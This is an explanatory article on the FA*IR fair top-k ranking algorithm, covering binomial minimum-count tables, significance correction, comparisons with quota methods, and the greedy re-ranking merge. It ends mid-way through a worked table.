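# FA*IR post-processing for fair top-k rankings: how it works and why it can fail to scale

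## The problem FA*IR solves and what it needs

FA\*IR is an algorithm for reordering ranked lists of people. It takes a list that another system has already ordered by score and, where necessary, moves members of a disadvantaged group up so that the group keeps a minimum presence throughout the list. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues presented it at the CIKM conference in 2017.

FA*IR deals with top-k rankings. For example, when a recruiter searches a job platform for "economist", the platform finds a pool of n people who fit and shows the k with the highest scores, in descending order. A prefix is the first i positions of such a list, so the list (A, B, C) has the prefixes (A), (A, B) and (A, B, C).

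Prefixes matter because most users do not read to the end of a ranking, so the mix of people they see can differ from the mix in the full list. In January 2017 Zehlike and colleagues collected search results from XING, a job platform that recruiters use mostly in German-speaking countries. The top ten results for economists were one woman, in first place, and nine men, while women made up 27% of the top forty. For market research analysts, the top ten included two men, while men made up 43% of the top forty. The team ran 54 queries and kept three with a clear gap between the top 10 and the top 40, so these cases show that the problem can occur but give little indication of how common it is.

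A biased score can produce such a pattern even if no one intends it. Zehlike and colleagues give the example of an employer who ranks pilots by hours flown. If airlines have given black pilots fewer chances to fly, those pilots have fewer hours and so appear less qualified. A machine learning model trained on past decisions can reproduce the same kind of bias.

Small distortions in scores can greatly distort a ranking. Suppose five men score 90, 88, 86, 84 and 82 and five women score 89, 87, 85, 83 and 81, so that men and women alternate in the ranking. Lowering every woman's score by four points puts men in the first three places, and lowering it by ten puts all five men above all five women.

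### Changing the ranking after the scoring

FA\*IR is a post-processing method, which means it changes only the finished ranking and leaves the data and the scoring model alone. Pre-processing methods clean the data before any model learns from it, and in-processing methods change how the model learns. *FAIRSEARCH* (Zehlike and Castillo, 2019) presents a software package that includes both FA\*IR and DELTR, an in-processing method that adds a penalty to the model's training objective whenever the protected group gets less exposure than the rest. An operator who wants a different balance has to retrain the model with DELTR, whereas with FA\*IR they change a parameter and reorder the list. *Scoring Is Not Enough* (2026) describes post-processing as the less widespread approach, which addresses fairness when the system produces its results.

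Post-processing is attractive in practice because the operator can treat the scoring system as a black box. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) adds that anyone can compare the rankings before and after to see what changed. *hyperFA\*IR* (2025) points out that FA\*IR adjusts a ranking only if the ranking fails the fairness test, so there may be no change.

*Fairness in Ranking* (2021) argues that the usual complaint about post-processing, that it sacrifices accuracy for fairness, assumes the original scores are correct. If those scores are biased, departing from them may not make the ranking any less accurate. That seems right, but without a better measure of quality, nobody can show that the reordered list is more accurate either.

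### The problem statement

Each candidate in the pool has a score and a label, protected or non-protected. Ordering everyone by score alone gives the colour-blind ranking. Zehlike and colleagues look for a list of k candidates that does the following, in this order of priority:

1. It keeps each group in score order, so that no woman stands below a lower-scoring woman and no man below a lower-scoring man.
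2. It satisfies the fairness condition at every prefix: the number of protected candidates among the first i must not fall significantly short of what a minimum proportion p would lead one to expect.
3. Among the lists that pass both requirements, it has the best selection utility, meaning that it leaves out better-scored candidates in favour of worse-scored ones by as small a margin as possible.
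4. Among the lists that remain, it has the best ordering utility, meaning the same for candidates inside the list who stand below someone with a lower score.

Both utility measures are based on the candidate with the largest loss. A candidate's loss is how far the lowest score ranked above them falls below their own. If the list omits someone with 84 points but includes someone with 81, the omitted person loses three points. Selection utility is the negative of the largest loss among omitted candidates, and ordering utility is the negative of the largest loss among included ones. The best possible value for both is zero, which the colour-blind ranking always reaches. Zehlike and colleagues chose the worst case over an average because it identifies the individual who loses most from the reordering.

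FA\*IR maximises utility subject to a fairness constraint, so the condition at each prefix must hold however much score is lost. The team mentions other versions of the problem, such as capping the utility loss, but FA\*IR solves this one.

### What the operator supplies

FA\*IR needs five things:

- a score for every candidate;
- a yes/no label saying whether the candidate belongs to the protected group;
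- k, the length of the list;
- p, the minimum proportion of protected candidates;
- α, the significance level, which is the risk the operator will accept of rejecting a ranking that a fair process produced.

fairsearch's *How to use the fair-search plugin*, a manual for the search-engine version, shows them at work on ten toy documents. Five carry the label "m" and five the label "f", and every "m" document matches the query better than every "f" document. The plain search returns m, m, m, m, m, f, f, f, f, f. With "f" as the protected value, p = 0.6, α = 0.1 and k = 10, the plug-in returns m, m, f, m, f, m, m, f, f, f. The best "f" document has risen from sixth place to third, and within each group the order is what it was before.

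Zehlike and colleagues assume that the pool is much larger than k and has at least k candidates of each kind, but the toy example has only ten documents, and its "m" documents run out after the seventh place. The manual therefore recommends fetching more results than the user will see. With k candidates from each group, neither group can run out, whatever the value of p. With fewer protected candidates, the top of the list will still meet the condition, but the tail may not. The pool also needs to be large because the statistical test relies on each pick leaving the mix of remaining candidates unchanged. This is nearly true when k is 40 and n is 100,000, but not when n is 60.

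The 2017 method also assumes a single protected group, so an operator concerned with both gender and disability needs an extension of it.

The last assumption is that the user already knows the outcome rests on what Zehlike and colleagues call "unreasonable or inappropriate grounds", since FA\*IR cannot determine why a group ranks low. *hyperFA\*IR* gives the example of ranking people by height, where women will tend to rank lower than men and the gap may be justified. FA\*IR would still reorder that list. *Fairness in Ranking* takes the use of a minimum proportion as a sign of the "we're all equal" worldview, which holds that groups do not differ in underlying merit and that a gap in scores reflects bias. Zehlike and colleagues are more guarded, noting that quotas generally stop short of perfect parity because qualifications can differ between groups for legitimate reasons.

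### Where p comes from

The operator takes p from a law or from a voluntary commitment such as a diversity charter, since FA\*IR does not compute it. Zehlike and colleagues give two legal examples: a 12% goal for workers with disabilities in US federal agencies, and a Spanish rule under which women had to make up at least 40% of the candidates in larger voting districts.

Neither rule translates directly into a value for a shortlist. The American figure comes from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. It is a target for a federal agency's whole workforce, and EEOC's *Affirmative Action for Individuals With Disabilities in Federal Employment* (2017) does not extend it to private employers. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023), in *§ 1614.203 Rehabilitation Act*, sets the target separately for higher and lower pay grades,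 and an agency does not lose approval of its plan solely for missing it. An operator who sets p = 0.12 for a list of job applicants is therefore using the figure for a new purpose.

The politics around such numbers also change. EEOC's *Additional Instructions for MD-715 Reporting for 2026* (2026) let agencies omit parts of their equal-opportunity reports while the commission replaces the reporting directive, but do not mention the 12% goal. In August 2026, the Department of Labor rescinded a set of affirmative-action rules for federal contractors, who had a separate disability goal of 7%. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the department was concerned that some contractors had treated their goal as a quota.

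Spain's rule was closer to the idea behind FA\*IR because it also applied to positions within the list. Each sex had to make up at least 40% of the whole list and of every run of five places (Junta Electoral Central, the country's central electoral board, 2007). Parliament has since tightened the rule. *Ley Orgánica 2/2024, de 1 de agosto, de representación paritaria* (BOE, 2024) requires most electoral lists to alternate women and men, but the 40% minimum still applies in places such as municipalities of 3,000 to 5,000 residents (Junta Electoral Central, 2025).

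Researchers don't have to meet a quota, so they can tune p. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports the best results in its own setup with p above 0.5.

### Coin tosses and false alarms

A Spanish electoral board could reject any list that fell short of two in every five places. FA\*IR is more lenient because it allows for luck. Zehlike and colleagues count a list as fair if it was filled by tossing a weighted coin at each position, a procedure they borrow from Ke Yang and Julia Stoyanovich. With probability p, the place goes to the best remaining protected candidate, and otherwise to the best remaining non-protected one. A real list fails the test if it has so few protected candidates that this procedure would rarely have produced it.

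The binomial distribution gives the answer. If the coin comes up "protected" with probability p, the chance of exactly x protected candidates in the first i places is

C(i, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)ⁱ⁻ˣ

where C(i, x) is the number of ways to choose x places out of i. Adding up these chances from zero to x gives the probability of x or fewer, which Zehlike and colleagues write as F(x; i, p). For five places and p = 0.4:

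| Protected candidates in the first five | Chance of exactly this many | Chance of this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 1 | 25.9% | 33.7% |
| 2 | 34.6% | 68.3% |
| 3 | 23.0% | 91.3% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 99.0% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 100% |

The coin yields two protected candidates in five on average, but about a third of the time it yields one or none. A strict rule of two in five would reject all of those lists. A test with a threshold of 10% rejects only the lists with no protected candidates, because the probability of getting none is 7.8%, which is below the threshold, while the probability of getting at most one is 33.7%, which is above it.

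Even so, the test will sometimes reject a list that the coin produced, which is a Type I error, or false alarm. *The Theory*, a page of the plug-in's documentation, explains this with a fair coin, p = 0.5, and a threshold of 10%. Three tosses produce no heads 12.5% of the time, so a list that opens with three men passes. Four tosses produce no heads 6.25% of the time, so the test rejects a list that opens with four men, even though one in sixteen fair lists opens that way.

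Raising the threshold α makes the test stricter and causes more false alarms, even though a larger α sounds more permissive. Lowering it lets more skewed lists through. Suppose the process behind a list favours men and picks a woman only 20% of the time. The list will open with four men in 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of cases, so a check at the fourth place alone will miss the skew more often than it finds it. FA\*IR checks every place from the first to the k-th, which gives it more chances to catch a skewed list but also more chances to reject a fair one.

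## The minimum number of protected candidates at each position

To check a list place by place, FA\*IR needs a rule for how few protected candidates are too few. Zehlike and colleagues state it as follows. If t of the first i candidates are protected, those i places pass when

F(t; i, p) > α

where F is the cumulative binomial probability from the coin-toss model. They call this the fair representation condition, and a ranking must meet it at every prefix. To limit false alarms over k checks, the real test replaces α with a stricter level, the corrected significance. For simplicity, the team leaves this correction out of its worked examples, which use α = 0.1 at every position.

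The test depends only on the number of protected candidates in the prefix, not on their scores or order. Each position i therefore has a minimum passing count, m(i). With p = 0.4, for example, the first five places fail with no protected candidates and pass with one, so m(5) = 1. The full list m(1), ..., m(k) is the minimum-count table, called an mTable in *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and Castillo, 2020). It depends on p, k and α but not on the candidates, so an operator can compute it once and reuse it for every search with the same settings. Checking a ranking then only requires comparing a running count of protected candidates with m(i) at each position.

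The two papers' definitions differ only when a prefix's probability exactly equals the threshold, which is rare. Such a prefix fails under the 2017 definition and passes under the 2020 one.

### Calculating the table by hand

For a fixed t, F(t; i, p) falls as i grows, so the minimum never goes down. If t protected candidates are enough for i positions, t + 1 are always enough for i + 1, so the minimum rises by at most one at each new position. The table is therefore easy to calculate by testing the current minimum at the next position and adding one whenever it fails.

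Take p = 0.5 and α = 0.1. As the fair-coin example showed, a list may open with three non-protected candidates but not with four, so the minimum rises to one at the fourth place. From there the count to test is one. Five tosses give at most one head in 6 of the 32 equally likely sequences, or 18.8%, so one is still enough at the fifth place. The rest follows in the same way:

| Position i | Count to test | Chance of that many or fewer | Minimum m(i) |
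|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 25.0% | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 12.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 6.3% | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 18.8% | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 10.9% | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 6.3% | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 14.5% | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 9.0% | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 17.2% | 3 |
| 11 | 3 | 11.3% | 3 |
| 12 | 3 | 7.3% | 4 |

The list must include at least one protected candidate in the first four places, two in the first seven, three in the first nine and four in the first twelve. These increases divide the list into blocks of four, three, two and three places. The blocks are uneven because the minimum has to be a whole number.

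A list needs its first protected candidate at the earliest position i where (1 − p)ⁱ ≤ α, so a smaller p delays this requirement. With α = 0.1, the position is seventh for p = 0.3, eleventh for p = 0.2 and twenty-second for p = 0.1. *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with ten credit applicants in which the best young applicant ranks tenth by score. With p = 0.3, FA\*IR moves that applicant up only to seventh place.

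A low p may require no protected candidates in a short list. If an employer set p to 12%, the disability goal for US federal agencies, the test would not require a disabled applicant until position 19, so a shortlist of ten with no disabled applicants would pass.

### Three job searches

Zehlike and colleagues apply the table to the top ten results of their three XING searches. The protected group is the gender that is scarcer near the top, which is women for economists and copywriters and men for market research analysts. For p = 0.4 and α = 0.1, the table requires at least one protected candidate in the top five and at least two in the top nine.

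| Search | Protected candidates in the top ten | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Economist | One woman, in first place | Fails at the ninth place, with one of the two required |
| Market research analyst | Two men, the second before the ninth place | Passes |
| Copywriter | One woman, in seventh place | Fails at the fifth place, with none of the one required |

The economist and copywriter lists both have one woman in ten, but the copywriter list fails four places earlier because its woman is ranked lower. It passes again at the seventh and eighth places, once she has appeared, so checking only the total for the top seven would have missed the problem. It fails again at the ninth.

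The results also depend heavily on p. With p = 0.5, the analyst list fails too, because it has only two men in the first nine places and the table requires three. With p = 0.3, all three lists pass, because the top ten then needs only one protected candidate, by the seventh place, which is where the copywriter list has its only woman. Women made up 27% of the top forty economists, which is closer to 0.3 than to 0.4. An operator who wanted the top ten to reflect the top forty would therefore find nothing to correct in the economist list, even though nine of its first ten people are men.

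### How far below p a list can fall

The minimum is lower than p times i because the test allows for bad luck. This allowance is large for short prefixes and shrinks, as a share of the list, for longer ones. For p = 0.5 and α = 0.1:

| Places | Expected protected candidates | Minimum | Minimum share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 30% |
| 20 | 10 | 7 | 35% |
| 40 | 20 | 16 | 40% |
| 100 | 50 | 44 | 44% |
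| 1,000 | 500 | 480 | 48% |

For long prefixes, the minimum share is approximately

p − 1.28 · √(p(1 − p) / i)

The square root is the standard deviation of the share that the coin produces, and the lowest 10% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below the average. Making the prefix four times as long halves the gap in share, but the gap in number of people still grows, from two in a prefix of ten to twenty in a prefix of a thousand.

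Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020), in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, find a similar pattern without coin tosses. They assume that every candidate's true quality comes from the same distribution, whatever its shape, and that candidates are ranked by true quality. On average, the top k then contains each group in proportion to its share of the pool, and a group's count rarely falls short of that by much more than √k. For k = 100, their formula gives at most about a 9% chance of a shortfall of eleven or more. A list can therefore be somewhat skewed even if the scores are unbiased, and FA\*IR's allowance grows at the same rate as these accidental shortfalls.

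However, this allowance for luck can cause a consistent shortfall when an algorithm uses it to build lists. If a fair coin decided who was on each list, shortfalls and surpluses of protected candidates would cancel out over many lists. But when the scores strongly favour unprotected candidates, a list that FA\*IR has reordered stays near the minimum every time. For example, when Zehlike and colleagues set p = 0.5 for a list of 1,000 people, 46% of the reordered list were protected. This is even lower than the 48% above, because the corrected significance is less demanding at each position. An operator who wants half the list to be protected candidates therefore has to set p higher than one half.

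### What a pass means

The null hypothesis is that the process that produced the list picks protected candidates with a probability of at least p. The test rejects it only when the list has improbably few protected candidates. A pass means that the test did not find under-representation, which is weaker than showing that the process is fair. If p is 0.5 but the process picks protected candidates only 30% of the time, about 49% of its lists would still meet every requirement in the table through the tenth place. Such a process is easier to detect in longer lists.

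The test is also one-sided. It sets no maximum, so a top ten made up entirely of protected candidates passes. *hyperFA\*IR* notes that the same approach can test for over-representation, either alone or together with under-representation.

### Fixed quotas

A simpler rule would require at least p times i protected candidates, rounded down, among the first i candidates. *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, by Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi, studies a general problem that includes this rule. The user supplies a lower and an upper limit for each group at each position, and the algorithm looks for the most valuable ranking within those limits. The lower limits can come from the rounded-down quota or from FA\*IR's table. Zehlike and colleagues present their statistical test as a way to choose the limits, which this approach left open.

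LinkedIn chose the quota, as described in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019). The paper presents several algorithms that aim to keep each group's count in the top i between p times i rounded down and p times i rounded up. LinkedIn deployed one of them, DetGreedy, which fills the list from the top. If any groups are about to fall below their minimum, DetGreedy takes the highest-scoring next candidate from those groups. Otherwise it takes the highest-scoring next candidate from the groups that have not reached their maximum. For each search, LinkedIn set p to each gender's share of the people who matched the recruiter's criteria.

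The quota is much stricter than FA\*IR near the top. With p = 0.4, it requires one protected candidate by the third place and two by the fifth. The copywriter list therefore fails at the third place, and the other two XING lists fail at the fifth. With p = 0.5, the quota requires five protected candidates in the first ten places, while FA\*IR requires three.

Geyik and colleagues say that the quota is easier to explain than a significance test. They also say it gives recruiters a consistent experience, because someone who learns the share of women in a talent pool will see about the same share in the top results. In a three-week trial of the quota in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of users, the proportion of searches that met the minimum for every gender rose from 33% to 95%, with no statistically significant change in how many messages recruiters sent or how many candidates responded positively.

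In a less encouraging outside audit, *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues collected LinkedIn rankings in 2025 and found that women were under-represented in the first 25 results of nearly every search they analysed in detail. The gap had mostly disappeared by about the seventy-fifth result. Rounding explains some of it, since the first three places can only contain a whole number of women, but a gap remained after the auditors allowed for this. They inferred gender mainly from first names and caution that LinkedIn may have changed its system since 2019, so the audit is weak evidence against the quota rule itself.

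Theory also supports quotas when scores are biased. In their 2020 paper, Celis and colleagues model bias as a factor that shrinks every score in the disadvantaged group, for example by half. If true quality is uniformly distributed and equal across groups, a minimum set at the group's share of the pool recovers almost all the quality that the biased ranking loses, and the operator does not need to know how large the bias is. Simulations based on scores from India's engineering entrance exam also showed large gains, including for minimums somewhat below the group's share. The result depends on the groups having equal or nearly equal true quality, which is often disputed.

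The main argument for a statistical test over a quota is that enforcing a quota moves candidates down to correct shortfalls that arose by chance. *hyperFA\*IR* points out that the top three places can easily all go to one group even if both groups are the same size. If a fair coin decides each place, this happens a quarter of the time. Over ten places, about 55% of lists made this way break the rounded-down quota for p = 0.5, while about 13% fail FA\*IR's table before the correction for repeated testing.

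That argument is strongest when the operator does not know whether the scores are biased. But FA\*IR assumes that the operator has already concluded that the outcome is unfair, so it seems odd to presume that every list is fair unless the test rejects it. The test makes more sense if the operator suspects bias in only some searches, or cannot tell how large the bias is.

The two rules differ partly in degree. A significance level close to 0.5 at each position would make FA\*IR's table nearly the same as the quota, because the median of a binomial distribution is always p times i rounded up or down. Lower levels allow the number of protected candidates to fall further below the quota.

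## Correcting for a test at every position

Zehlike and colleagues choose the corrected significance, α_c, so that the k tests together reject a fair list with probability α. They calculate it using the coin-toss definition of a fair list.

### What counts as a fair list

Yang and Stoyanovich (2016) introduced the coin-toss procedure in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*. Their coin comes up "protected" with a chosen probability f. When one group runs out of candidates, the other fills the remaining places without further tosses.

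Yang and Stoyanovich called this procedure an "unfair ranking generator". They were designing measures of unfairness and wanted test data with a known degree of bias, which f controlled. With five men and five women, f = 0 puts all the men first. Their example for f = 0.3 is M, M, F, M, M, F, M, F, F, F. The last three places go to women because no men are left. In tests on lists of 1,000 items, their main measures indicated the least unfairness when f matched the protected group's share of the pool.

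Zehlike and colleagues replace f with the operator's p, whatever the makeup of the pool. If an operator sets p = 0.5 for a profession in which 20% of people are women, a fair list is still defined as one generated by tossing a fair coin.

It is enough to calculate the error rate for a process that picks a protected candidate with probability exactly p, because a process with a higher probability will miss the minimum less often.

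### Why the false alarms add up

Each test on its own rejects fewer than 10% of fair lists when α = 0.1, but a list must pass every test, so the overall rejection rate can exceed 10%. With p = 0.5, the required number of protected candidates rises at the fourth, seventh, ninth and twelfth places. If each place is equally likely to go to a protected or an unprotected candidate, the first seven places can be filled in 128 equally likely ways. In 8 of them, the first four places contain no protected candidate, so the list fails at the fourth place. In another 4, the list passes that test but has only one of the two protected candidates it needs by the seventh. Together, these failures account for 9.4% of fair lists. The test at the ninth place raises the total to 12.9%, and the test at the twelfth raises it to 14.6%.

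In a 2022 paper, Zehlike and colleagues simulated fair lists of 5 to 5,000 places with two protected groups and found that, without a correction, longer lists failed more often. An infinitely long list would be certain to fail. The shortfall that an uncorrected test tolerates grows with the square root of the prefix length, and by the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about long runs of random events, the number of protected candidates will eventually fall further below its expected value than that.

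A common remedy for repeated testing is Šidák's correction. If k independent tests each reject a fair list with probability α_c, the list passes all of them with probability (1 − α_c)ᵏ. Setting this equal to 1 − α gives

α_c = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k)

which is about 0.0105 for ten tests and α = 0.1.

FA\*IR's tests are not independent, however, because the prefixes overlap. The first five places include the first four, so a list with no protected candidate in the first four fails the test at the fourth place and has an even chance of failing again at the fifth. Many of the failures therefore occur in the same lists. The tests over the first ten places reject 13% of fair lists, whereas independent tests with the same individual error rates would reject 30%.

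Šidák's correction is therefore too conservative. It keeps the false-alarm rate so far below α that the test misses many skewed lists it could have caught.

### The 2017 calculation

Zehlike and colleagues calculate the failure probability directly instead of using Šidák's formula. The failure probability is the chance that a fair list falls below the table's minimum count at one or more positions.

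The calculation first divides the table of required minimums into blocks, each ending at a position where the minimum rises. Between these positions the minimum stays the same, and the number of protected candidates never falls as the list gets longer. A list that meets the minimum at the end of one block therefore cannot fail before the end of the next, so the calculation only has to check the block ends. It leaves out any positions after the last increase because they cannot cause a failure.

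Adding up every combination of block counts that passes would take far too long for a long list. But two lists with the same number of protected candidates at the end of a block have the same chances from there on, however they reached that number. The calculation can therefore treat them together and carry forward one probability for each count:

1. Start with a count of zero, which has probability 1.
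2. For the next block, use the binomial distribution to find the probability of each possible number of protected candidates in it. Combine these with the counts carried forward to get the probability of each new total.
3. Drop the total that breaks the table. At the end of block j the minimum is j, and every list still in the calculation had at least j − 1 protected candidates before the block began, so only the total j − 1 has to go.
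4. Repeat for each block, then add up the probabilities that remain. The sum is the chance that a fair list passes, and one minus the sum is the failure probability.

For p = 0.5, α_c = 0.1 and k = 12, the blocks have four, three, two and three places. After the first block, the probabilities of having zero to four protected candidates are 6.25%, 25%, 37.5%, 25% and 6.25%, and the calculation drops the total of zero. A list can reach a total of two after the second block with one protected candidate in each block (25% × 37.5%) or with two in the first and none in the second (37.5% × 12.5%). The calculation adds these probabilities and carries forward the sum, 14.1%. A list with one in the first block and none in the second (25% × 12.5%, or 3.1%) has a total of one, which the calculation drops because it is too low.

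| Block | Places | Total dropped | Probability dropped | Probability remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | 0 | 6.25% | 93.75% |
| 2 | 5–7 | 1 | 3.13% | 90.63% |
| 3 | 8–9 | 2 | 3.52% | 87.11% |
| 4 | 10–12 | 3 | 1.71% | 85.40% |

A fair list therefore passes 85.4% of the time and fails 14.6% of the time.

This is the failure probability for one value of α_c. The team suggests a binary search to find the value that brings this probability to α. The search tries the middle of the possible range, builds the table for that value and calculates the failure probability. If the probability exceeds α, the search continues in the lower half of the range, and otherwise in the upper half.

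Zehlike and colleagues also checked the calculation by simulation. They generated 10,000 random lists for settings including k = 1,000 with α_c = 0.01 and k = 1,500 with α_c = 0.05. The share of lists that failed closely matched the calculated values.

### The published levels

The 2017 paper lists the resulting levels for α = 0.1. For p = 0.5, they compare with Šidák's correction as follows:

| k | α_c (2017) | First protected candidate required by | Minimum in the top ten | α_c (Šidák) | First protected candidate required by (Šidák) |
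|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.0313 | 5th place | 2 | 0.0026 | 9th place |
| 100 | 0.0207 | 6th place | 2 | 0.0011 | 10th place |
| 1,000 | 0.0096 | 7th place | 1 | 0.0001 | 14th place |
| 1,500 | 0.0084 | 7th place | 1 | 0.00007 | 14th place |

Between k = 100 and k = 1,000, Šidák's level falls to a tenth, while the 2017 level falls only by about half, because most of the 900 extra tests nearly repeat earlier ones. The correlation between the counts in the first i places and the first j places is √(i/j) when i < j. It is 0.32 for the first 10 and first 100 places, but 0.95 for the first 900 and first 1,000.

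The correction weakens the requirements at the top of a long list. For p = 0.5, the uncorrected table requires at least three protected candidates in the top ten, but the corrected table requires only two when k is 40 and only one when k is 1,000. It therefore makes sense to set k close to the number of results people actually look at.

α_c depends less on p than on the length of the ranking. For k = 1,000, it ranges from 0.0093 at p = 0.6 to 0.0140 at p = 0.1.

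The paper has a dash instead of a value for α_c at k = 40 with every p from 0.1 to 0.4, and at k = 100 with p = 0.1 and p = 0.2. Zehlike and colleagues explain that no α_c yields the required significance when k and p are small.

This is because the minimum has to be a whole number of people. As α_c falls, the table stays the same for a while and then changes at one position, and the failure probability drops suddenly. At k = 40 and p = 0.1, one of these drops is from 11.9% to 8.0%. The table with the 11.9% failure probability requires one protected candidate by the 24th place and two by the 40th. A slightly lower α_c removes the second requirement, and no table has a failure probability between the two. The drops are smaller in longer lists with a higher p, so some table usually comes close to the target.

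### A list of twenty

The PyPI documentation for *Fair search core for Python*, a package that implements FA\*IR, gives an example with k = 20, p = 0.25 and α = 0.1. A fair list with these settings has five protected candidates on average.

Without a correction, the table requires one protected candidate by the ninth place, two by the fifteenth and three by the twentieth. A fair list can break it in three ways:

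- It has no protected candidate in the first nine places. The probability is 0.75⁹, or 7.5%.
- It has exactly one in the first nine places and none in the next six. The probability is 22.5% × 17.8%, or 4.0%.
- It passes at the ninth place, has exactly two by the fifteenth and none in the last five. The probability is 13.4% × 23.7%, or 3.2%.

The total is 14.7%, almost half as much again as the operator agreed to.

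The corrected table requires one protected candidate by the ninth place and two by the sixteenth, and no longer requires a third. The first kind of failure still has a probability of 7.5%. The second now needs seven places in a row without a protected candidate, which lowers its probability to 3.0%. The total failure probability is therefore about 10.5%. In the documentation's simulation of 10,000 fair lists, 10.8% failed this table, although the same page lists different calculated failure probabilities.

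The next looser table moves the first requirement from the ninth place to the tenth and leaves the second at the sixteenth. Its failure probability is about 9.0%. No value of α_c produces a table between these two, so no value gives a failure probability of exactly 10%.

Correcting the table so that it rejects fewer fair lists also makes it miss more unfair ones. Suppose p is 25%, but the process behind the list picks protected candidates only 10% of the time. The uncorrected table would reject 73% of that process's lists, and the corrected table 57%. Šidák's correction would require only that one protected candidate appear in the first nineteen places. It would reject just 0.4% of fair lists, but only 14% of the lists from the biased process.

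### Searching the tables in order

The jumps are a problem for the binary search. In the list of twenty, the search first tries α_c = 0.05, which gives a failure probability of 6.3%. That is too low, so it tries 0.075 and gets 9.0%. The next two levels, 0.0875 and 0.08125, both give 11.5%, and 0.078125 gives 10.5%. The search then closes in on about 0.0751, where the failure probability jumps from 9.0% to 10.5%, so it could keep halving the interval forever without reaching 10%.

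In a 2020 note, Zehlike and colleagues report that the 2017 adjustment did not work for very short rankings with a low p, and correct it by searching over tables instead of levels. The method covers one protected and one non-protected group, although the note's title refers to "two protected groups".

The first step is to restrict the search to "legal" tables, those that some significance level produces. A table of twenty entries that starts at zero or one and rises by at most one at each position can take 2²⁰ forms, or about a million, but very few of these come from applying the same level at every position.

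They then order the legal tables by the sum of their entries, which they call the mass. The first five for the list of twenty are:

| Sum of entries | Places where the minimum rises | α_c that produces the table | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 9, 15, 20 | 0.0913 to 0.1 | 14.7% |
| 18 | 9, 15 | 0.0802 to 0.0913 | 11.5% |
| 17 | 9, 16 | 0.0751 to 0.0802 | 10.5% |
| 16 | 10, 16 | 0.0635 to 0.0751 | 9.0% |
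| 15 | 10, 17 | 0.0563 to 0.0635 | 8.1% |

No two legal tables with the same k and p have the same sum, so the sum can serve as a label. Lowering α_c never increases an entry. If two levels produce different tables, the table from the lower level has at least one smaller entry and no larger ones, so its sum is smaller. For k = 20, the largest possible sum is 1 + 2 + ... + 20 = 210, so there are at most 211 legal tables, including the one that requires no protected candidates.

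The search still halves the range of α_c at each step, but it now stops once the tables at the two ends of the range have sums that differ by one, because no other table can lie between them. It then returns the table whose failure probability is closer to α. In the list of twenty, it stops at the sums 16 and 17 and picks 17, because that table's failure probability of 10.5% is closer to 10% than the 9.0% for 16. The note also calculates the failure probability with a recursion instead of the 2017 procedure, but this does not change which table is correct.

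This method can also fill in cases that the 2017 paper left blank. For k = 40 and p = 0.1, the closest table has a failure probability of 11.9%, slightly nearer to 10% than the alternative at 8.0%.

The note states that exactly one legal table exists for each sum, but its proof shows only that there is at most one, and some sums have none. With p = 0.5, for example, the probability of no protected candidates in the first four places is 6.25%, and so is the probability of at most one in the first seven. When α_c drops below 6.25%, both requirements move back one place together, so the sum falls by two and no table has the sum in between.

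For k = 12 and α = 0.1, no table has a sum of 17, and the tables on either side of that gap are also on either side of the 10% target. The table with a sum of 18 has a failure probability of 11.1%, and the table with a sum of 16 has a failure probability of 7.5%. The stopping rule in the note requires sums that differ by one, so as written it would never end the search here. A programmer can fix this by also stopping the search when the two levels are very close together.

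### Closest to α or no higher than α

Choosing the closest table can give an error rate above the α that the operator asked for. *hyperFA*IR*, which estimates the correction by simulation, instead takes the largest α_c that keeps the failure probability at or below α. For the coin-toss version of the list of twenty, this rule would choose the table at 9.0% rather than the one at 10.5%.

The two tables differ only in whether the first protected candidate must appear by the ninth or the tenth place. The stricter limit on false alarms reduces detection only slightly here, since the table at 9.0% would still reject 55% of the lists from the biased process above, compared with 57% for the table at 10.5%. The stricter limit also fits the meaning of α better, because an α of 10% is the highest risk of rejecting a fair list that the operator accepts.

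For very short lists, the correction may change nothing. For the top ten results in the three XING searches, the uncorrected table for p = 0.4 has a failure probability of 11.1%. The next looser table, which requires the first protected candidate by the sixth place instead of the fifth, has one of 8.7%. The 2020 search keeps the uncorrected table because 11.1% is closer to 10% than 8.7% is. Under the rule in *hyperFA\*IR*, the copywriter list would fail at the sixth place, one later, but all three results would be the same.

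## Building the re-ranked list

With the corrected table in hand, FA\*IR builds the list by a greedy merge, which means that it fills the places from the top down and never goes back to change one. Zehlike and colleagues first put the candidates into two queues, one protected and one non-protected, each with the highest score at the front. The algorithm then does the following at each place i:

1. Count the protected candidates already in the list.
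2. If there are fewer than m(i), take the protected candidate at the front of the queue, whatever the scores.
3. Otherwise, compare the candidates at the front of the two queues and take the one with the higher score.

Group membership therefore overrides the scores only where the list would otherwise fall short of the required minimum, m(i). The number of protected candidates in the first i places is the larger of m(i) and the number in the first i places of the colour-blind ranking. Protected candidates never rank lower than in the colour-blind ranking, and non-protected candidates never rank higher. A ranking that already passes the test is unchanged, except perhaps for ties.

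### The list of twenty, reordered

The PyPI documentation applies the merge to twenty candidates with scores from 20 down to 1, of whom the six with the lowest scores are protected. The corrected table requires at least one protected candidate in the first nine places and at least two in the first sixteen. The colour-blind ranking fails at the ninth place because its first protected candidate is in fifteenth.

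| Places | Minimum | Scores chosen | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0 | 20 to 13 | Non-protected candidates have higher scores |
| 9 | 1 | 6 (protected) | The table requires a protected candidate |
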